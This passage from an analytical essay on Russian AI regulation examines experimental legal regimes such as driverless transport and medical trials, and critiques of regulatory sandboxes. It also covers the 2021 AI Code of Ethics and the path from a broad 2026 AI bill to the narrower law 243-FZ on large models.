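The other figures measure activity. With a quarter of a million users, the trials are more than a formality, but Grudtsinov reports no numbers for accidents, complaints or patients whose health improved. In the Federation Council's official summary (2026), *Представлен государственный доклад о реализации экспериментальных правовых режимов*, Kolesnikov explains that the government decides to change the underlying rules when a trial meets all its targets. The choice of targets therefore matters a great deal, because a trial measured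 only by kilometres driven and parcels delivered could meet them all without showing that the technology was safe.

Moscow remains the busiest test site. It had six regimes by late November 2026, mainly for driverless transport, after adding one for delivery robots in October, according to Olishevskiy's *Искусственный интеллект в Москве* (2026). The city introduced its driverless tram in stages. Moscow Metro's *Беспилотный трамвай* (2025) describes tests from May 2024 with a driver on board and no passengers, followed by regular passenger trips from September 2025. The operator says the tram broke no traffic rules during the first stage.

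### Insurance, harm and data

Participants have always been liable for harm they cause during a trial, even if they were acting lawfully. At first, though, insurance was compulsory only if a trial's programme required it. Law 169-FZ of July 2024 made participants insure their liability for harm to people's life, health or property and to companies' property. This improved protection for potential victims, since a start-up with no money could not otherwise compensate them.

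The same law provides for a commission to investigate any harm caused by a trial and give an opinion on who was responsible. If a driverless truck hit a car on the M-11, the truck, its software, the haulier or the road equipment might be the cause, and an injured driver would struggle to find out which. Neznamov and colleagues do not explain who sits on the commission or how independent it is of the ministries that approved the trial.

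Law 169-FZ also requires each programme to set out how participants may use intellectual property created during the trial, according to *Разъяснение законодательства*, an explanatory note from a local prosecutor's office. The Concept had left open who should own works produced by AI. Within the regimes, the answer now depends on the programme.

The national regimes are somewhat stricter about data than the Moscow experiment first appeared to be. Participants can process anonymised personal data without consent if their programme provides for it. But they cannot pass it to anyone else, and Law 258-FZ requires them to destroy it once they leave the trial. These rules address one of Gowling WLG's objections to the Moscow law, but they do not settle what happens when anonymisation fails.

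### Do sandboxes benefit anyone besides the participants?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the best-known regulatory sandbox for financial start-ups about a decade ago, and more than 50 countries followed. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Hilary Allen (2025) finds that the evidence on sandboxes mostly concerns the participating firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the British sandbox helped young companies raise capital and innovate, but they could not rule out that investors simply treated admission as a stamp of approval. They also did not claim that the public was better off overall.

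Allen, a law professor at American University, also doubts that regulators learn as much as they expect. Only companies that want relaxed rules apply, so officials learn nothing about competitors that designed their products to comply with the law. Officials who select a company may also start to want it to succeed. There may be ways to learn that require fewer resources. A 2019 report by a UN adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandboxes without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

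Parts of this criticism fit Russia well. The economy ministry helps to approve the trials, leads their evaluation and reports on them to parliament. The participants write the reports on which the evaluation is based. An organisation representing business has a formal role at the beginning and end of a trial. Law 258-FZ gives no equivalent role to passengers, patients or road users, who can only take part in the public discussion.

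Other parts of Allen's argument carry over less easily. Her evidence comes largely from finance, where an advice office can often tell a company how to comply with existing rules. But advice would not let KAMAZ run a driverless truck on a road where the law requires a driver. Her doubts about whether generative AI is worth encouraging also rest partly on outdated examples from 2024, such as a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word.

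Defenders argue that sandboxes also benefit the public. Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes at length, says that a sandbox lets regulators find and reduce risks in a controlled setting and respond to new technology much faster than legislation can. The FCA reported that it had worked with companies to build consumer safeguards into their tests. The Russian medical trial gives this argument some support because it ended in a rule change that patients outside the trial can use. The support would be stronger if the ministry published what happened to the trial's participants, including any whose condition the system missed.

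## The case for soft law and trials before binding rules

The trials are part of a broader argument that companies should work under ethical codes, technical standards and supervised experiments until officials know enough to write general binding rules. Neither of Neznamov's two main articles sets out this argument in full, so a reader has to piece it together from his own claims and the state policies he reports, and then fill some gaps.

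### The argument step by step

The case for soft law and trials starts from the speed of AI's progress, which Neznamov and colleagues call "explosive". They also report that countries are wary of universal AI laws and prefer more flexible rules, but they don't explain why a fast-moving technology needs soft law. Russian developers have explained why. In Bobrov's *Закон для нейросети* (2026), Valentin Malykh, who runs language model development at a subsidiary of the telecoms company MTS, says that new leading models now appear every week, while the average bill took about six months to get through the last Duma.

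This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a new model doesn't always make a rule obsolete. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size could become outdated quickly, but one that lets a doctor overrule an AI diagnosis would work just as well with next year's software.

The argument also relies on AI differing by sector. On this point, Neznamov and colleagues mostly report state policy, such as the Digital Economy programme's call for a flexible approach to each sector. Denis Astafyev, the founder of a financial technology platform, gives Bobrov the good example of a single model that can write greetings or help a doctor analyse medical data. Repeated checks make sense for the medical use, but for a greeting card generator they would add costs and do little for safety.

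This is the most convincing part of the case, but it supports separate rules for separate uses rather than waiting to regulate. Russia has adopted some binding rules without waiting for a general AI law. The government approved rules for registering medical AI in November 2020. A law of July 2023 requires websites to disclose their use of recommendation algorithms and forbids using them in ways that violate people's rights.

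Neznamov was again reporting policy in 2019 when he wrote that early general rules could block useful work. He took the claim from the Strategy and added no evidence for it.

Soft law and trials are then supposed to guide companies in the meantime and show lawmakers which rules they need. Neznamov and colleagues make the first claim, calling ethics a key regulatory tool for safety and human rights. Officials make the second more clearly. Rustam Tikhonov, a department director at the economy ministry, said in 2021 that the experimental legal regimes let the state watch a technology develop and reach a balanced view of its risks, according to an AI supplement in Kommersant (2021). Neznamov and colleagues describe the regimes mainly as a way to test products and get access to data, so it is an inference that they also expect the regimes to show lawmakers which rules they need.

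The last step in the argument is that binding law should follow soft law and trials. Neznamov and colleagues want a comprehensive system that includes statutes, but they don't say that soft law must come first or what should trigger the move to hard law, such as a number of completed trials or a serious accident. Without a trigger, a government could accept every other premise and still put off legislation indefinitely.

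### The changing meaning of "hybrid"

The labels in the two articles make the argument harder to follow. In 2019 Neznamov used "hybrid" to mean planning documents plus binding rules, as in the EU but not in Russia. His definition did not include a voluntary code of ethics.

By 2025, "hybrid" meant a combination of statutory, ethical and technical regulation, and it described how Russia differed from the EU. Government officials had already called for a hybrid approach in September 2023, at a session on AI led by Prime Minister Mishustin, saying it would make Russia a comfortable jurisdiction for developing safe AI. In their final paragraph, Neznamov and colleagues define the approach more narrowly, as developing "principles and standards" for the sectors that use AI, and do not mention statutes.

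A hybrid country in the 2019 sense must have significant binding rules, while one in the narrowest 2025 sense might have almost none. Someone who read the articles in order could easily misread them as saying that Russia had moved closer to the European model, when Neznamov and his colleagues meant nearly the opposite.

The term "horizontal" is even more confusing. Lawyers normally use it for a single set of rules across all sectors, like the EU's AI Act, and use "vertical" for rules written sector by sector. Neznamov and colleagues use it this way when they say the world is cautious about "universal horizontal legislation". But two pages later they write that Russia, unlike the EU, has chosen a horizontal model instead of a vertical one. They may mean that Russian policy covers the whole economy, or the English translation may be wrong. Most of the binding rules they then describe, such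 as those on driverless vehicles and medical software, are vertical.

### How the code of ethics works

Russia's main piece of soft law is the AI Code of Ethics, which companies began signing in October 2021. The AI Alliance drafted it with the government's Analytical Center. Until then, only Sberbank, Yandex and the software company ABBYY had similar rules of their own, according to Kommersant.

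The 12-page code puts people's interests first, forbids discrimination and keeps responsibility for the consequences of AI with humans. Signatories should assess risks, protect personal data and tell people when they are dealing with a machine, at least where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake. The code also says that the state should control the use of "strong" AI, a category well beyond current products.

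An organisation that joins has two months to appoint an ethics officer or set up an internal ethics commission to deal with disputed cases. A central commission, based at the AI Alliance, considers applications and keeps a public register of signatories. The plan also included voluntary certification and a collection of the best and worst ways of handling ethical problems. By late November 2021 there were 25 signatories, including Sberbank, Yandex, MTS and several universities, and the government hoped for about 100 by the end of the year.

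In the same supplement, Neznamov said the code already covered all the main principles of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so Russia needed no further documents to comply. He also thought the Russian code had a wider range of mechanisms for putting it into practice and was more pragmatic, focusing on specific cases. He noted that the EU was preparing stricter rules and that the Council of Europe was working on a binding treaty, but he did not argue there that soft law was better than either.

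The government was less consistent. In one interview, deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that ethics supplements laws and technical standards but cannot replace them, and also called self-regulation an alternative to stricter state regulation. He ruled out making the code compulsory, at least until the government saw direct risks of companies breaking it.

### What the developer survey supports

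The share of developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. That is the only evidence Neznamov and colleagues offer about how developers experienced this approach. A government AI centre ran the 2023 survey with the state-owned pollster VTsIOM.

Neznamov and colleagues describe the respondents as AI developers, but the survey's title refers to people "interested in AI development", which could include managers, students and researchers. The article doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the question. Its footnote for the 2021 survey links instead to a 2024 index of how ready Russian industries are for AI, so readers cannot check the 35% figure there.

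Even if both figures are right, they suggest only that most of these respondents did not find Russia's existing rules a serious burden in 2023. This fits the case for soft law, since most AI rules were voluntary or applied only to certain sectors. But it doesn't show that soft law caused the fall. Respondents might have worried less about regulation because another problem, such as access to advanced chips after the 2022 sanctions, had become worse. The survey also doesn't measure how a binding law would have affected them.

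It also leaves out the people on whom companies use AI, who may find the rules too weak even when developers are content with them. In a 2021 poll that Kommersant reported, 94% of Russians said that AI in medicine should only suggest options and a human should decide.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a voluntary code is that nobody can enforce it, and a company that dislikes it can decline to sign. At the 2021 forum, Yakov Somov, director of the education company Lektorium, said that start-ups should ignore ethics, look for a sustainable business model and leave ethical questions to the state and large corporations.

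Supporters reply that a code can have effects without fines. Yandex's Alexander Kraynov said that user trust is a business's most valuable capital and that the code helps to build it. Compliance might also become a condition of state support. Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice-president of MTS, added that if enough companies follow the code, it may become a business custom, which Russian law recognises as a source of law. A court could then take the code into account.

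These replies apply best to large companies with a reputation to protect or a state subsidy to lose, and hardly apply to a small firm selling recruitment software under an unfamiliar name. Buyers could refuse to deal with firms that hadn't signed, and ABBYY's Olga Minaeva proposed ordering state companies to refuse in sensitive fields such as medicine. But the code would then no longer be voluntary in practice. Andzhey Arshavskiy of the oil company Gazprom Neft opposed any compulsion, saying it would kill everything good in the initiative, and described signing as an advertising campaign "in a good sense". That description weakens the case for the code, because an advertisement commits a company to very little.

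Another objection is that the industry helps to write its own rules. Sberbank belongs to the alliance that drafted the code and hosts its commission, and Neznamov, a Sberbank employee, became the commission's first chairman. The commission will find it difficult to criticise the alliance's largest members. Defenders can point to the companies' expertise, and Chernyshenko said that officials and public organisations had also discussed the draft. Large companies also don't necessarily gain from soft rules. Bobrov points out that they can afford tests and lawyers more easily than small developers can, so strict rules might strengthen their position. This is a fair reply to the charge of pure self-interest, but it doesn't make the commission independent. The commission would be more independent if it included patients, consumers and outside researchers with the power to publish their own findings.

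Another problem with the trials is that most are in transport and health, and none that Neznamov and colleagues describe involves a general-purpose language model. A driverless truck has a fixed route, a known operator and accidents that officials can count, while a language model might write school essays and computer code for millions of people whom its developer never meets.

The best reply is that the law can regulate uses, as Astafyev suggests. A trial of a language model that summarises hospital records would give useful results for that task, whatever else the model can do. But sector trials are poorly suited to answering questions about the model itself, such as how well its developer has secured it and what documentation outsiders can inspect. The 2026 AI law addresses these questions.

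### A broad bill and its critics

Russia had been moving towards a general AI law for some time. In February 2025 public discussion began on a bill, "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia", intended to provide a comprehensive framework. Neznamov and colleagues mention the bill and a working group that met at the Duma, but neither endorse nor criticise the bill.

The digital ministry's bill of 18 March 2026 was also broad. BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists duties for developers, operators, owners of AI services and users. Developers would have to remove features that could lead to discrimination and model the risks of the system's intended use. Operators would have to keep records of incidents and suspend a system immediately if it threatened life or health. Service owners would have to label synthetic audio and video. Each would be liable for harm from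 defects that reasonable care would have revealed, unless it had taken steps to prevent the harm.

Citizens could also demand an explanation and a human review when an AI system, acting without human involvement, made a decision that affected their rights. In some cases they could insist on service without AI. Most of these rules would have taken effect in September 2027.

The bill was hard law in the ordinary sense, since the state could inspect operators and order them to fix violations. The firm BGP Litigation calls it "soft" regulation, but seems to mean that it was flexible and based on risk. Several of the bill's duties resembled principles in the 2021 code, especially those on discrimination and telling people they are dealing with AI. This brought the bill close to the last step of the argument, in which binding rules take over from voluntary ones.

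The bill soon met resistance. The presidential council on civil legislation criticised it, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May Elvira Nabiullina, the head of the central bank, told a banking congress that overregulation was now the main risk with AI. Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026) reports that she accepted that the law should define general concepts and encourage Russian models, but said everything would "just come to a standstill" if the state started restricting AI in detail before people understood the risks.

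This is close to the warning that Neznamov reported in 2019, though Nabiullina is more specific about what a law should contain. The "soft regulation" she prefers also differs from voluntary codes. The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) combines soft regulation with a technology-neutral approach, and a regulator can regulate AI lightly while enforcing its ordinary rules on lending or fraud. Her forecast deserves attention because she supervises a sector that uses a lot of AI, but she cited no project that regulation had stopped. The heads of VTB and Alfa Bank agreed with her, which is unsurprising because the rules would bind their companies.

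### The narrower law

By 22 June the government had cut the bill to 13 articles. It now covered only large models, with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Mironenko's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026) reports that the bill no longer included compulsory labelling of synthetic content or tougher liability for service owners. It also did not ban foreign models, according to Business FM's *Российский законопроект об ИИ сместил фокус на фундаментальные языковые модели* (2026).

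The Duma then passed it in all three readings within two days, as CNews reported. Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the cybersecurity group InfoWatch, complained that a week between introduction and adoption was unprecedented for the IT industry and that the law ignored experts' views (BFM.ru's *Наталья Касперская высказалась о «спешно принятом» законе об ИИ*, 2026). The episode weakens the claim that parliament is too slow for AI, since it can evidently move very fast when the government wants it to, though here at the expense of consultation.

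The president signed the law, No. 243-FZ, on 26 July, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. The rules on model categories, developers' duties and labelling start on 1 March 2027. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out most of the final rules:

| Who | What the law requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Developers of "sovereign" and "national" models | Must secure the model, set rules for operating it and keep enough technical documentation to assess its safety |
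| Developers of other large models | Have no specific duties as developers |
| Anyone who provides a large model for use | Must tell users who owns the rights to what it produces and on what terms they can use it |
| Owners of social platforms with over 500,000 Russian users a day | Must let users label AI-made content, if the platform can carry advertising aimed at Russia |
| People who make audio or video with a large model | May label it but don't have to |
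| The government | May reserve some uses, such as state information systems, for sovereign and national models |

Sovereign and national models must come from Russian-controlled companies and process data in Russia. A national model can include open foreign components, while a sovereign one can use only domestic ones, according to Goncharuk's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure the government will decide. In return, developers can get state support and train these models on publicly available works without infringing copyright.

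The heaviest duties therefore fall on developers who want a special status and its benefits, which makes the law a mixture of hard law and incentives. It changes little for a company that doesn't seek the status, but that choice could become less free. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the government can require sovereign or national models in sensitive areas, so a developer that depends on state customers might have to qualify or lose its market.

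The statute looks much closer to Nabiullina's preference than the March bill did, although this doesn't prove that her speech changed the bill. It fits the soft-law argument less well. Voluntary rules and trials did come first, but the statute mainly covers technological independence and support for large Russian models. Lawmakers could not have learned how to test a language model for spiritual and moral values from trials of driverless trucks and remote medicine.

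Neznamov and colleagues wrote their article before either version of the 2026 bill existed, and it could support parts of both. Their call for a comprehensive system fits the March bill, while their emphasis on removing legal barriers fits the narrower law. Presenting the final text as Neznamov's policy would therefore be wrong.

The law also leaves a gap for people affected by AI decisions. If a bank's model refused someone a loan, the March bill would have let them demand an explanation and a human review. They can still rely on the older personal data law, which generally forbids purely automated decisions with legal consequences unless the person agrees in writing. BGP Litigation points out that this protection was in some ways stronger than the March bill's. In October 2026 experts published a separate draft law on the safe use of AI that included a right to refuse AI in certain cases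 and human review of important decisions.

How light the new law is will depend on secondary rules. The digital ministry said in October that it was preparing six government resolutions to fill in the details. Sergey Karpovich of the IT company T1 told Bobrov that he supports this method because officials can update such rules more easily than a statute. But officials can also use them to add burdens without another vote in parliament. By late November, an expert had warned in Business FM's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) that a digital ministry document could slow Russian models with bureaucratic obstacles.
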